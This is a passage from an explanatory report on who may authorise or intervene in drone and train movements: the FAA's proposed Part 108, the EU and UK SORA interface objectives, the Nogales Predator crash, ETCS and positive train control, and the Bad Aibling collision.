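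If so, a drone could fly with nobody monitoring it, provided its manufacturer had designed it for this and the FAA had accepted the design. Manufacturers would have an incentive to leave the coordinator out, because a drone that needs no staff is cheaper to run. When accepting an aircraft, the FAA would have to catch any manufacturer that was too optimistic, before the drone had flown many routes.

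### One person, several drones

A flight coordinator could supervise several drones at once if the manufacturer's instructions allowed it. The FAA would also evaluate, case by case, proposals to fly multiple drones. Part 107 allows flying multiple drones at once only with a waiver.

How risky this is depends on whether the drones need help at the same time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one coordinator supervises ten drones, and that each needs three minutes of attention once every 20 flying hours. If problems arise independently, the chance that one of the other nine drones will need help during those three minutes is about

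9 × 3/1,200 = 2.25%.

This might be acceptable if the drones can hover safely for a few minutes. But if a sudden storm affects all ten, the coordinator handles them one by one, and the last waits 27 minutes, by which time its battery may be flat. Supervision of a large fleet therefore works only if each drone can reach a safe state by itself when a problem affects many at once. The coordinator is most useful for isolated faults, and an application that relies on the coordinator in a storm should be treated with scepticism.

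### Objections from pilots and operators

DroneUp opposes removing the remote pilot, although a delivery operator might be expected to welcome fewer staffing rules. It argues that the change would undermine the certification standards US aviation safety depends on, and that "flight coordinator" is an ambiguous term. The FAA's reasoning about automation partly addresses these objections, as does the fact that the existing certificate requires little. Part 107 pilots pass a knowledge test, or complete training if they already fly crewed aircraft, but they take no skills test. An employer may learn more about whether someone can handle a particular drone from five recent hours flying that model than from the certificate.

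The FAA can also suspend or revoke the certificate, for example after a drug conviction or a refusal to take an alcohol test, but a flight coordinator would not have one. Final authority would also move from a person in charge of one flight to a supervisor in charge of a fleet, who cannot follow every drone. Companies would have to record which staff they assigned to each flight. These records would help investigators afterwards but would not give the staff more power during the flight.

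Other critics want people to keep a more active role. According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the public comments, industry groups and many operators objected that the proposal would in effect rule out traditional hands-on piloting. The University of Notre Dame's *Building the Bridge to the Autonomous Sky* gives the example of a drone at a wildfire. The drone flies a preset grid by itself, while an operator adjusts its path as the crew on the ground send instructions, which is a different job from only checking that the automation is working.

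The FAA also proposes to stop granting Part 107 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight, so operators who want a pilot in command of a distant drone would lose that option. This weakens an answer the FAA could give, that it designed Part 108 for highly automated flights and that Part 107 remains available for others. A counter-proposal in DroneXL (2025) would restore the option for simple, low-risk flights, with a remote pilot in command as the only required role. This seems a reasonable answer to the wildfire example, though the FAA would then run two systems for similar flights. Existing waiver holders have a more immediate complaint, that the FAA's proposal gives them no clear way to move to the new rules.

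Pilots of crewed aircraft object mainly to the right-of-way rules. Under Part 107, drones give way to every other aircraft unless the FAA waives the rule. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would in some circumstances have to give way to the drone (AOPA, *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*). AOPA, whose members are mostly private pilots, wants drones to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast. NAAA, the trade association for crop-spraying pilots, warns in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) of severe danger to crewed aircraft at low altitude.

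The proposal contains exceptions, including for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, for busy controlled airspace and for the most densely populated areas. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period to ask about right of way and electronic broadcasting, so it evidently did not think these exceptions settled the matter. The notice has the same title as the proposal, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*.

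### Where the proposal stands

The FAA published its proposal almost 11 months late. President Trump then wanted a final rule by February 2026, but the agency missed that date too. On 10 July 2026 the final rule went to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews regulations for the White House. The statutory deadline of 7 December passed without a rule, and the review was still under way the next morning, according to *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

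The new roles have no legal force until the FAA issues a final rule, and the agency may have changed them since the proposal. It has made large changes to drone proposals before, such as dropping a plan to make drones transmit their identity over a network.

### One delivery under three sets of rules

Suppose a hospital in farming country wants to send a box of dressings by drone to a clinic it owns and runs 8 km away. The hospital also owns the drone and the dressings. The drone weighs 10 kg with its load, and nobody at the hospital can see it for most of the flight.

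| Decision | Part 107 with a waiver | EU specific category | Part 108 as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve flights out of sight | FAA, through the waiver | National aviation authority, through an operational authorisation | FAA, through a permit and approval of the area |
| Release this flight | Remote pilot in command | Remote pilot or, if autonomous, whoever the hospital's procedures name | The hospital, under its operations supervisor |
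| Intervene during the flight | Remote pilot in command | Remote pilot, unless the operation is autonomous | Flight coordinator, if the manufacturer's instructions require one |

The hospital can use a Part 107 waiver only because it carries its own goods. If it charged a neighbouring pharmacy to carry medicines, it would need to fly under the air carrier rules. Under Part 108, a package delivery permit would last two years and cover only that type of operation, so the hospital would need another permit to survey its roof with a drone flown out of sight.

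Suppose a crop-spraying plane crosses the route. Under Part 107, the remote pilot must make the drone give way, unless the FAA has waived that rule too. Since this pilot cannot see either aircraft, the hospital would have had to explain in its waiver application how the pilot would learn of the plane, perhaps from observers along the route or a traffic sensor.

In the EU, the authority would have considered such encounters before approving the flights. It might have accepted a promise to fly only outside spraying hours, or a procedure for the remote pilot to land the drone when a plane approaches. If it had allowed autonomous operation, the drone would have to avoid the plane without help.

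Under the proposed Part 108, the drone would have to detect the spraying plane and give way if the plane was broadcasting its position. If it was not, the plane would probably have to give way to the drone over open farmland. The drone would broadcast an identification signal, but crewed aircraft have no equipment to receive it, and the proposal generally bars drones from using the position broadcasts that crewed aircraft can pick up. The plane's pilot would therefore have to spot a 10 kg drone by eye while flying low over a field. If the drone's instructions did not require a flight coordinator, the pilot could be the only person able to prevent the collision.

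## What must a drone's controls and displays do?

A person who may intervene in a drone flight also needs controls that do what they expect and a display that shows what has gone wrong. European and British regulators set requirements for both, which are stricter for riskier flights. The FAA's Part 108 proposal would also restrict the controls, leaving the flight coordinator without a stick or throttle. A 2006 crash in Arizona, in which an experienced pilot shut off his drone's engine without realising it, shows why console design matters.

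### The crash near Nogales

On the night of 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone was patrolling the Mexican border for U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The aircraft had a 66-foot wingspan and could weigh up to 10,000 pounds. The pilot, who worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics, sat in a ground station at an Army airfield, at one of two nearly identical consoles. A Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other.

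Both consoles had a "condition lever", but its function depended on which console was flying the aircraft. On the flying console, the forward position opened the fuel valve, the middle position closed it, and the rear position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and operators usually left it in the middle, which locked the iris. If the pilot then transferred control to the camera console, that middle position cut off the fuel.

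The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reconstructs the flight from recordings and interviews. The pilot took over at 03:00, and his console later froze. Under the checklist, there should have been a pilot in each seat, and he should have matched the second console's levers to the first's before switching. He said he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. He transferred control at 03:32:57. The recording shows the lever in the stop position one second later, and an engine-out warning appeared three seconds after that.

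The pilot could not tell that the engine had stopped. The second console's main display showed no engine data, because camera operators do not use it. The engine warning appeared on a lower screen among several other warnings, in no order of priority, and the station sounded the same tone for every fault. An avionics technician heard the tone but thought it meant the loss of a satellite link. The pilot saw the aircraft losing height and told the technician the second console had frozen too. They switched off the ground transmitter so the aircraft would follow its preprogrammed lost-link route, which included a climb. With its engine stopped, the aircraft could only glide. It sank too low for the ground station's radio to reach it and crashed at about 03:50, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was injured.

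The second console was working, and the pilot should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and restart the engine, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP. In 2004, a Coast Guard crew had accidentally cut the fuel to a very similar aircraft, also while switching positions, and restarted the engine.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the absence of a flight instructor, whom CBP had required to be present when he flew. It listed the repeated console freezes, the manufacturer's maintenance and CBP's weak oversight as factors. It made 22 recommendations, 17 to CBP and five to the FAA. The first two in the letter concern the equipment. The NTSB wanted General Atomics to prevent accidental engine shutdowns and to make the system display clear warnings of dangerous faults in order of urgency.

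The recommendations seem to explain the accident better than the probable cause does. A checklist was the only safeguard against a camera setting closing the fuel valve, and the US military's safety standard ranks procedures as the weakest kind of protection. A design change proposed after the crash would have blocked the transfer while the levers were in different positions, turning the check into an interlock. When the NTSB wrote its letter, it could not judge the change because CBP and General Atomics had not released enough detail.

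### Three objectives for the interface

In Europe and the UK, drone operators in the specific category usually meet interface requirements through SORA. SORA assigns each operation a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI, based on the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft. Unlike a railway SIL, a SAIL grades the whole operation instead of one function. At a higher SAIL, the permitted rate of loss of control is lower, and the operator must meet SORA's 17 safety objectives more strictly. The objectives numbered 18 to 20 concern the interface. The current EU text is EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), which introduced SORA version 2.5 through Decision 2025/018/R.

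Objective 18 requires automatic protection of the flight envelope, the range of speeds and structural loads within which the aircraft can fly safely. For example, if a pilot orders a turn so tight that it would overload the wings, the software must limit the turn. At SAIL III, the protection must handle any single mistaken input in normal conditions. From SAIL IV, it must handle several errors, in both normal conditions and emergencies. The objective does not apply if the operator shows that the pilot is not in the loop.

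This protection would not have saved the Predator, which could glide within its envelope all the way to the ground. The envelope limits how an aircraft flies but not where it goes, so a drone flying steadily towards a hillside is also within its envelope.

Objective 19, safe recovery from human error, is closer to what happened at Nogales. It covers mistakes by anyone involved, such as a crew member loading a package so badly that it falls off, or forgetting to extend an antenna mast. The designer must provide systems that detect such errors or recover from them, such as safety pins, commands that the crew must acknowledge, and fuel monitoring. A console that blocked control while its lever positions didn't match would be a good example. At SAIL III the objective requires only industry best practice, and from SAIL IV it requires a standard or method that the authority accepts. It doesn't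 list the errors to look for, so a designer could overlook the iris lever at either level.

Objective 20 requires somebody to evaluate how people will use the interface, which could reveal problems the designer missed. The controls and displays must be clear and succinct, and must not confuse the crew, tire them unreasonably or contribute to dangerous errors. Any screen that observers use to follow the drone's position must not interfere with their scanning the sky or talking to the pilot.

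### How much proof each level needs

The EU requirements grow as follows. At SAIL I, operators do not have to show compliance with any of the three.

| SAIL | Envelope protection (18) | Error recovery (19) | Human factors evaluation (20) | Evidence about the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | None | None | Inspection or analysis | Designer's statement of compliance |
| III | One error, normal conditions | Industry best practice | Inspection or analysis | Designer's statement of compliance |
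| IV | Several errors, any conditions | Accepted standard or method | Demonstration or simulation | EASA design verification report |
| V | As SAIL IV | As SAIL IV | As SAIL IV | EASA type certificate |
| VI | As SAIL IV | As SAIL IV | As SAIL IV, plus workload, emergency delay and alarm priority | EASA type certificate |

A demonstration or simulation can show what a pilot will do when the screen freezes at 3:30 a.m., if the evaluators include that situation. An inspection can find a badly labelled button but is unlikely to reveal how the pilot will react.

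At SAIL VI, the evaluators must check that the crew's workload stays acceptable in emergencies, and examine how well the emergency procedures work and how long they are likely to take. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second, its warning reaches the screen after two seconds, and the pilot needs another five to understand it and respond. The drone will have travelled 140 metres by then, so an emergency procedure that needs it to turn within 100 metres will fail even if the pilot makes no mistakes.

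The evaluators must also analyse whether to rank alarms and emergency procedures by how critical the situation is. It is odd that this requirement appears only at the highest level, because ranking alarms takes little work while a designer is still drawing the screens, and a pilot at SAIL IV can face two alarms at once just as easily. The general ban on confusing displays arguably covers it at lower levels, though.

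For low-risk operations, EASA also accepts flight hours as evidence. The designer must complete at least 30 hours of representative test flying without a failure for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II and 3,000 for SAIL III. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λ is about 3/T, so 3,000 hours without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours.

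The tests must follow the operator's procedures and reach the limits of the planned flying, but they may still be weak evidence about an interface. The Nogales aircraft had flown 1,217 hours when it crashed, four times the SAIL II minimum. Its lever was dangerous only during a transfer between consoles, so hours of ordinary patrol did not test that danger.

### Where the EU and UK texts differ

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) sets almost the same technical requirements as the EU, but differs on who must show that they are met. In the EU, national authorities authorise operations while EASA is responsible for design. The designer must therefore provide most of the evidence for the interface, and from SAIL IV must get EASA's approval. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) says the evidence for design objectives up to SAIL III is mostly declarations.

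In Britain, the applicant supplies the evidence to the CAA. For envelope protection, under the CAA's *OSO 18*, the regulator may assess the details at SAIL III and must assess them from SAIL IV. *OSO 18* also defines "multiple inputs" as mistakes made at the same time, or a second mistake made while the drone is recovering from the first. The EU text does not specify this. On error recovery, the CAA's *OSO 19* follows the EU text closely and adds functional tests to the examples.

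CAA's *OSO 20* has larger differences. A British applicant may use a drone with a SAIL mark, a certificate that the model meets the technical requirements for a given level, but must still show that the interface suits the intended operation, for instance in a report explaining the choice of drone. This is a sensible addition, since a screen that works well for mapping a field may work poorly for flying close to a power line.

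At SAIL VI, the British evaluation must verify that the alarms have the correct priority, whereas the evaluation in the EU text considers whether they need prioritising. According to the CAA guidance, several failures can set off several alarms and distract the pilot from working out a response. The design or the procedures may then minimise the less important alarms.

Britain also accepts flight hours as evidence at SAIL IV, where EASA considers the method unfeasible. If the required hours keep growing tenfold with each level, SAIL IV would need 30,000 hours, or 1,500 from each of 20 drones. A large delivery company might manage this, but few others could.

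Both texts are means of compliance, and they leave a lot to judgment. In *How the World Is Addressing Human Factors in Drone Operations*, Ley and Carnaroli (2026), two former US transport officials, point out that SORA is a tool for assessing risk and does not prescribe standards of human performance. They write mainly about crew fitness, but the same is true of displays. None of the three objectives sets a maximum number of alarms or a time within which a pilot must be able to recognise a failure.

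### Controls that the product must have

The EU's product law, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945, is more specific. It defines classes from C0 to C6, and a manufacturer must meet the requirements of a class before putting that class's label on a drone. Classes C0 to C4 are for the open category, and C5 and C6 are for the standard scenarios.

Class C4, which mostly suits model aircraft, bans automatic control modes, so the pilot has to fly the drone. The exceptions are stabilisation that does not directly affect the drone's path and some help when the link fails. Class C2 requires a low-speed mode, except on fixed-wing models. The pilot can select this mode to limit the speed to 3 metres per second, which reduces what the pilot can do by mistake. With the mode on, the pilot may fly as close as 5 metres to bystanders, instead of 30.

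Drones in classes C5 and C6 must have a way for the pilot to end the flight. It must force the drone down and stop it from moving sideways under power, and on a C5 drone it must also soften the impact, for example with a parachute. The regulation requires it to be independent of the automatic flight control system. Otherwise a software fault could both send the drone off course and disable the pilot's way of stopping it. Ending a flight like this may destroy the drone, but that can be acceptable because nobody is aboard.

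### When the command link fails

A drone's link is lost when the remote pilot can no longer intervene in its flight control. The product regulation requires drones in classes C1, C2 and C3 to have a reliable and predictable way to regain a lost link or to end the flight with less danger to others. A C5 drone must also let the pilot monitor the quality of the link, and must give one alert when the link is likely to fail and another when it has failed.

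Under SORA, an operation is still under control if the link drops and the drone flies home along a planned route. EASA reserves the term "loss of control" for situations that no contingency procedure can handle or whose outcome "heavily relies on providence". The operator must also meet containment requirements, which keep the drone from leaving its approved volume after a probable single failure.

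The Predator's lost-link plan was poor. The aircraft would normally climb at full power for 51 seconds, fly to a first waypoint and then follow a set route until somebody restored the link. If nobody did, it could not land and would crash somewhere along the route when its fuel ran out. A contractor had chosen the waypoints with an internet satellite map, and the NTSB found that nobody had used another method to check that they avoided populated areas.

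The pilots did not fully understand the plan either. The pilot who set up the flight had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, although the aircraft patrolled at about 15,000. CBP had also changed some routes without telling air traffic control. If, before the link failed, the display had shown what the aircraft would do next, someone might have spotted the low altitude.

The plan also assumed a working engine. When the engine stopped, the aircraft ran on its battery and saved power by shutting down equipment, including the satellite link that could have served as a backup. The automatic ignition system needed that link to work. The transponder also shut down, so controllers lost the aircraft's identity and altitude. The crew switched off the ground transmitter, their remaining means of control, to put the aircraft into a safe state that it could not reach.

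### Which requirements answer the Nogales failures

EASA's *RPAS Human Factors* (2016) is a special condition for some drones that need a type certificate. It addresses remote pilots' lack of many of the sensory cues available in a cockpit. A pilot on board the Predator, for example, would probably have heard or felt the engine stop. The condition therefore requires alerts to use at least two senses and the system to show when it has not accepted a pilot's input.

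| What went wrong | What the NTSB recommended | Present requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The console took control with its lever in the fuel cut-off position | Prevent accidental engine shutdowns | Objective 19; the special condition also requires applicants to identify how control switches over |
| The pilot skipped the checklist, and his training had omitted handovers in flight | Train pilots in emergencies and keep a backup pilot available | SORA's separate objectives for procedures and training |
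| One tone served for every fault, and the screen did not rank warnings | Give distinct warnings in order of urgency | Special condition; objective 20 at SAIL VI |
| The display hid the engine data and did not explain the freeze | Show engine failures and console freezes clearly | Objective 20 from SAIL II; special condition |
| The lost-link route had no safe place to end | Send the aircraft to a safe crash zone | Link-loss rules for product classes; SORA containment |
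| Engine failure cut power to the transponder and satellite link | Keep essential systems powered and allow a restart without the ground radio | SORA's objective for safe design |
| Technicians restarted frozen consoles without finding the cause | Find the cause and set up a maintenance programme | SORA's maintenance objective |

These answers are in engineering terms only. EU drone law exempts border patrols, and the special condition covers much lighter aircraft than the Predator B. The FAA had limited authority over a government aircraft and had temporarily waived the requirement for CBP to certify that this one was airworthy.

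The backup pilot has the weakest counterpart, since objectives 18 to 20 do not call for a second person. Ley and Carnaroli cite NASA incident data in which 58% of the drone operators who filed reports were working alone. Regulators also have not settled how drone crews and other airspace users should communicate. The NTSB wanted regular meetings between drone pilots and controllers. But Ryan reported that in 2026 the US Government Accountability Office still found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

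### Flying without a stick

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would simplify the controls much more drastically, which is the opposite of Europe's approach in class C4. Under "simplified user interaction", a flight coordinator could not fly with a stick, yoke, throttle, pedals or the joysticks on a hobby controller. The coordinator could use buttons, knobs and touchscreens only for simple commands, such as a change of speed, altitude or heading, according to the preamble quoted by DroneXL. To climb, for example, the coordinator would enter a new altitude, and the software would work out the thrust needed.

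The restriction prevents some mistakes, such as leaving a fuel lever in the wrong position, because the coordinator has no such lever. Flying by hand is also harder from a distance, because the pilot cannot feel the aircraft move and the radio link adds a delay. The FAA wants to let one coordinator supervise several drones, which would be difficult if one of them needed continuous steering. Simple commands also help justify the coordinator's light qualification requirements.

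The main objection to simple commands is that they work only while the automation does. An order to climb is useless if the motors have failed, and harmful if a faulty altitude sensor is making the drone climb into a helicopter's path. A coordinator can also give a wrong heading as easily as a pilot can push a stick the wrong way. Envelope protection keeps the drone intact, but if a crewed aircraft suddenly appears, the safest manoeuvre may be one that breaks the drone. A separate control to end the flight, as in classes C5 and C6, would give the coordinator a crude way to sacrifice the drone.

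Nogales partly supports both sides. The Predator could normally restart its engine automatically, but not with the lever in the cut-off position, so the software treated a leftover camera setting as if the pilot had chosen it. Removing the lever would have prevented that. Once the engine had stopped, though, the crew needed a person who could work out why. The pilot's former instructor came into the station and saw that the controls were in the wrong positions, but the station had already lost contact with the aircraft.

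To recognise this, the instructor had to know what the controls did and see how they were set, but he did not need manual flying skill. Banning manual flight therefore seems reasonable for a highly automated drone if the coordinator can see why it is in trouble and has commands for the likely failures, such as restarting a motor or landing at once. A coordinator who could change only speed, altitude and heading could not have restarted the Predator's engine.

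## What authorises a train to move?

In normal running, a signaller chooses a train's route, and the signalling equipment clears the train to move only after checking that the track is safe. When the equipment fails, people have to authorise movements themselves, without the checks that normally catch their mistakes. Near Bad Aibling in Germany in 2016, 12 people died after a signaller authorised a train to pass a signal that the equipment had correctly kept at stop.

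### From the signaller's request to the brake

The signaller requests a route, for example by pressing the buttons for its start and end on a panel. The interlocking, the equipment that keeps conflicting movements apart, then moves the track switches into position and locks them. It checks that no train occupies the track, and it blocks any route that would conflict with this one. If the route crosses a road, it may also wait for the barriers to close. The signal clears only when every condition is met. Otherwise it stays at stop, even if the signaller requests the route again.

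With ETCS, the permission reaches the cab as a movement authority. On many lines, a computer called a radio block centre gets the state of the route from the interlocking and sends the authority by radio. On others, transponders between the rails pass it to the train. The authority gives the on-board computer the limits on how far and how fast the train may go. The furthest point is the "end of authority", where the target speed is zero.

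An authority to move permits the driver to go but does not require it. Under the European Railway Agency's *ETCS Driver's handbook*, a driver with an authority may leave a station only when the train is also ready for service and the departure time has come.

As the train runs, the computer works out whether it could still stop in time. If the train travels at speed v, its brakes take t seconds to bite and it then slows at a rate a, it needs a distance of

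vt + v²/2a.

For a train at 160 km/h (44.4 metres per second) with a delay of 4 seconds and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², the stopping distance is about 1,590 metres. ETCS warns the driver well before the remaining distance falls to that figure, and brakes if the driver does not. It enforces speed limits in a similar way. Where the limit is 100 km/h, the standard settings trigger the emergency brake at 107.5 km/h. If the train still passes the end of authority, ETCS "trips" it, keeping the emergency brake on until the train stops.

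The equipment can therefore block both the signaller and the driver, but it relies on people for some of its data. When a train's make-up changes, the driver has to determine, enter and validate the new train data. If the driver overstates the train's braking performance, the computer will brake too late. The interlocking also cannot detect a fallen tree.

### When the equipment cannot give permission

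If a track sensor fails and shows an empty section as occupied, the interlocking holds every train outside it. The line stays closed until somebody checks that the section is empty and lets a train through.

The European Railway Agency's *ERTMS Operational Principles and Rules* (2015) lists three things that can authorise a train to move: a trackside signal showing proceed, a movement authority and a written order. (ERTMS is the European system that combines ETCS with train radio.) A written order can let a driver pass an end of authority, continue after a trip, or start in "staff responsible" mode when no ETCS movement authority is available.

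In this last mode, ETCS no longer vouches for the track ahead. The driver is responsible for obeying the order and usually has to run on sight, slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle. The equipment keeps only part of its power to intervene:

| Mode | Who or what establishes that the track is clear | What ETCS still enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Full supervision | Interlocking | Speed limits and the end of authority |
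| On sight | Driver, by looking | A low speed limit and the end of authority |
| Staff responsible | Signaller, under national rules, and usually the driver by looking | A low speed limit, and a stop where a transponder commands one |

The default speed limit is 30 km/h in on-sight mode and 40 km/h in staff responsible mode, though each railway can set its own limits. A written order or a local restriction may require the driver to go slower.

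To pass an end of authority, the driver stops, gets the signaller's authorisation and selects the override function. This suppresses the trip, by default for 60 seconds and 200 metres, and puts the train into staff responsible mode. Procedure requires the signaller's authorisation, but the on-board equipment does not check that it has been given. A driver who misunderstood a conversation could select override as easily as one with a valid order, and only the low speed limit would reduce the danger.

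Drivers can also help the system recover by confirming, when the radio block centre asks, that the track is free as far as the next signal or marker. According to the handbook, they may confirm this only if they can make sure of it. If a driver does not answer, the on-board system imposes no extra restriction, so a driver in fog has no reason to guess.

### The words that replace a signal

A written order can take the place of a signal, so the EU regulates its form. The common operating rules contain nine "European Instructions", according to *Operation and Traffic Management* (2021), a summary by EIM, an association of railway infrastructure managers. Instruction 1 authorises a driver to pass an end of authority or a signal at stop. Instruction 2 lets a train proceed after a trip, and instruction 7 lets it start in staff responsible mode. Others withdraw permission, for example by ordering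 a train to remain at a standstill or revoking an earlier instruction.

The ETCS rules are in Appendix A of the regulation, and the method for safety-related conversations is in Appendix C. The signaller and driver first identify themselves, the signaller by signal box or control centre and the driver by the train's number and position. The signaller then dictates the instruction, including its own number and the train and place it applies to. The driver writes it down and reads it back. The signaller confirms or corrects it, and the driver may act only on the confirmed version.

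Railways must also record these conversations, and the train's recorder must log any override of the train control system. An investigator can then compare what the signaller authorised with what the driver did.

Reading an instruction back catches a wrong number or a misheard signal name, but not a signaller's mistake about where the trains are. If the signaller wrongly believes the line is empty, the driver will repeat the instruction perfectly and the signaller will confirm it. The signaller's check before the call that the train can safely proceed therefore matters most. The EU leaves much of this check to national rules because it depends on the local signalling.

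The rules are becoming more uniform, though. The next version of the ETCS rules, the European Union Agency for Railways' *ERTMS Operational Principles and Rules* (2019), introduced common trackside marker boards. The European Commission's *Règlement UE 2023/1693* (2023) then added requirements to harmonise ERTMS operation further. Britain reviewed the same provisions for the 2025 issue of its *Operation and Traffic Management NTSN*, but aimed to keep only the mandatory requirements strictly necessary for trains to run across different networks.

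### Positive train control in the United States

US railroads similarly combine enforcement and conversation. A dispatcher may authorise a train by signal or by "mandatory directive", which is any movement authority or speed restriction that affects a railroad's operation. On lines without signals, dispatchers usually authorise trains by directive.

Federal rules for sending a directive by radio are similar to the European ones and in some respects stricter. The employee who receives a directive must give their identity and location, copy it in writing and immediately repeat all of it. Nobody may copy a directive while operating the controls of a moving train. The conductor and the engineer (the driver) must each have a written copy before the train acts on it, and the crew must treat an incomplete directive as if the dispatcher had never sent it. A second person in the cab can notice that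 the engineer has misread the limits, although both depend on the same dispatcher.

Positive train control (PTC) enforces a train's authority to move. An on-board computer compares the train's position and speed with that authority and applies the brakes if the crew do not act in time. Under Part 236, the US signalling regulations, PTC must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, entry into a work zone without permission, and movement through a main-line switch in the wrong position.

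The dispatcher still decides which train goes first, and the crew must keep watch at low speed. The regulation counts a collision as "prevented" if trains must run at restricted speed and PTC enforces the upper limit of that speed, typically 15 or 20 miles an hour, so a train can still hit a stationary one at 15 miles an hour without PTC intervening. If the equipment fails during a journey, the train must generally slow down until the crew can report the failure.

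Like ETCS, PTC protects best against mistakes in the cab, because it enforces the authority it receives even if that authority is wrong. If a dispatcher wrongly releases track that a maintenance gang is still using, and the release reaches the train as valid data, PTC will not stop the train from entering it. Dispatching software can block overlapping authorities, but it cannot detect a gang whose protection the dispatcher has already removed.

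### The collision at Bad Aibling

On 9 February 2016, two passenger trains were due to pass each other at Kolbermoor, a station on a single-track line in Bavaria. One signaller at Bad Aibling, the next station to the west, controlled both stations from a push-button panel dating from 1977. The official report, the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung's *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), reconstructs what happened:

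| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| By 06:38:35 | The signaller sets a route out of Kolbermoor for the westbound train, too early |
| From about 06:39 | He tries to clear the exit signal at Bad Aibling for the eastbound train, but it stays at stop |
| About 06:43 | He shows a substitute signal there, and the train leaves at 06:43:38 |
| About 06:45 | He shows a second substitute signal further along the line; the westbound train leaves Kolbermoor at 06:45:02 on a proceed signal |
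| 06:46:20 | He makes an emergency call |
| About 06:47 | The trains collide |

The interlocking had correctly prevented the eastbound train's signal from clearing, because the westbound train already had permission to enter the single track. The signaller had apparently forgotten the westbound train's route and concluded that the equipment was faulty. He tried to release the line by pressing an auxiliary button together with the button for the eastbound signal, but nothing happened. Pressing it with the button for the westbound signal instead would have returned the exit signal at Kolbermoor to stop.

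He then used the substitute signal, a set of white lights that lets a train pass a main signal at stop. The panel counted each use, but the interlocking did not check whether another train was coming. The rules required the signaller to establish that the last train had cleared the line or order the next one to run slowly, on sight. He replaced the required check with a quicker one on the panel, which the rules did not allow in that situation, and the eastbound train ran without that order.

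He realised his mistake about 40 seconds before the trains collided. His radio had one emergency button for calling trains and another for calling trackside workers and neighbouring signallers. He pressed the second, so neither driver heard him. He pressed it again when he got no response, but by then the trains had collided. The investigators concluded that the first call would have prevented the collision if it had gone to the trains. Either train could have stopped from 100 km/h in roughly 300 metres.

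Eleven people died in the crash, seven passengers and four railway staff. One of the 27 people with serious injuries died two months later, and another 63 had lighter injuries.

The signaller had been playing an online game on his phone for almost 22 of the 31 minutes before 06:40:47, against the rules. The game probably contributed to his confusion about where the trains would pass, but he was no longer playing when he showed the substitute signals. Pachl (2019), in *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling*, criticises the criminal proceedings for concentrating on this distraction and giving little weight to why every other safeguard failed. Jörn Pachl is a professor of railway operations whose institute wrote the human factors analysis for the investigation, so his view is not wholly independent of the report, but the report's findings support his criticism.

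For example, the panel did not show which way trains had permission to run on this stretch. A 1984 instruction had called for railways to add a direction control to such lines, but for existing equipment only as far as funds allowed. Nobody had added one here. With it, the signaller would have had to press two buttons to reverse the direction of traffic, and arrows would have shown him the current direction. The local rule book also contradicted itself about which type of signalling the line had, and the correct procedure depended on the type.

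### What the investigators recommended

The first of the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung's six safety recommendations was to merge the two emergency calls into one button. The signaller had practised the correct call the previous September but had never had to make a real one. Removing the choice between calls would probably have helped more than extra training, since he had practised in calm conditions and had about 40 seconds to act in the emergency.

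The second was to review the rules on direction controls and set binding requirements for adding them to old installations. Others covered the rule book, and one proposed organising it by the steps of a train's journey instead of by technical function. The investigators also wanted more simulator training, and wanted training to address distraction and having too little to do.

They also asked for rules on how to identify a fault. The German rules covered what to do once a signaller had diagnosed a fault, but not how to diagnose one. Under Swiss rules, signallers must at first assume that they have missed a step or that another movement is blocking the signal, and may treat the problem as a fault only after ruling out both. According to Pachl, the German network operator adopted this wording in summer 2018.

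This instruction is useful, but it asks a signaller who is already confused to doubt their own understanding. At Bad Aibling, the signal's failure to clear was the warning, and the signaller explained it away. A rule could make this less likely, but it could not stop a signaller who was sure they had ruled out everything else.

### Would a second person have prevented it?

The German rules partly relied on a second person. On a line like this one, a signaller authorising a train past a stop signal had to notify the signaller at the next station, who had to block the opposite direction and confirm the block. But the same man held both posts, so in effect he would have had to send the messages to himself.

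A separate signaller at Kolbermoor would very likely have prevented the accident, because they would have set the westbound train's proceed signal and so known about it. A colleague sitting next to the signaller at Bad Aibling would have been a weaker safeguard, because they would have seen the same uninformative panel and might also have believed there was a fault. The signaller authorised the eastbound train twice, about two minutes apart, and missed the error the second time because both decisions were based on the same belief.

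Even an independent person would miss some errors, perhaps one in ten by Swain and Guttmann's estimate for checkers. Staff at the signal box used the substitute signal 12 times in the three months up to the accident, so in a network with many such boxes there would be many occasions when both people could be wrong.

Staffing is another difficulty, because adding a second signaller would have left both signallers with less to do. The one signaller on duty that morning had a workload of only about 50%. Pachl writes that accidents caused by signallers in recent years had almost always happened at small, rather boring locations, where attention drifts.

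The driver of the westbound train at Kolbermoor already knew that the signal was clear. The signaller was waiting for this driver to call and confirm that the train had stopped to let the other pass. Drivers usually made this call, but no rule required it, and a driver with a proceed signal had no reason to make it. If the rules had made the signaller obtain that confirmation before using the substitute signal, the driver could have told the signaller that the signal was clear. This would have required one phone call and no extra staff.

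### Would a technical lock have prevented it?

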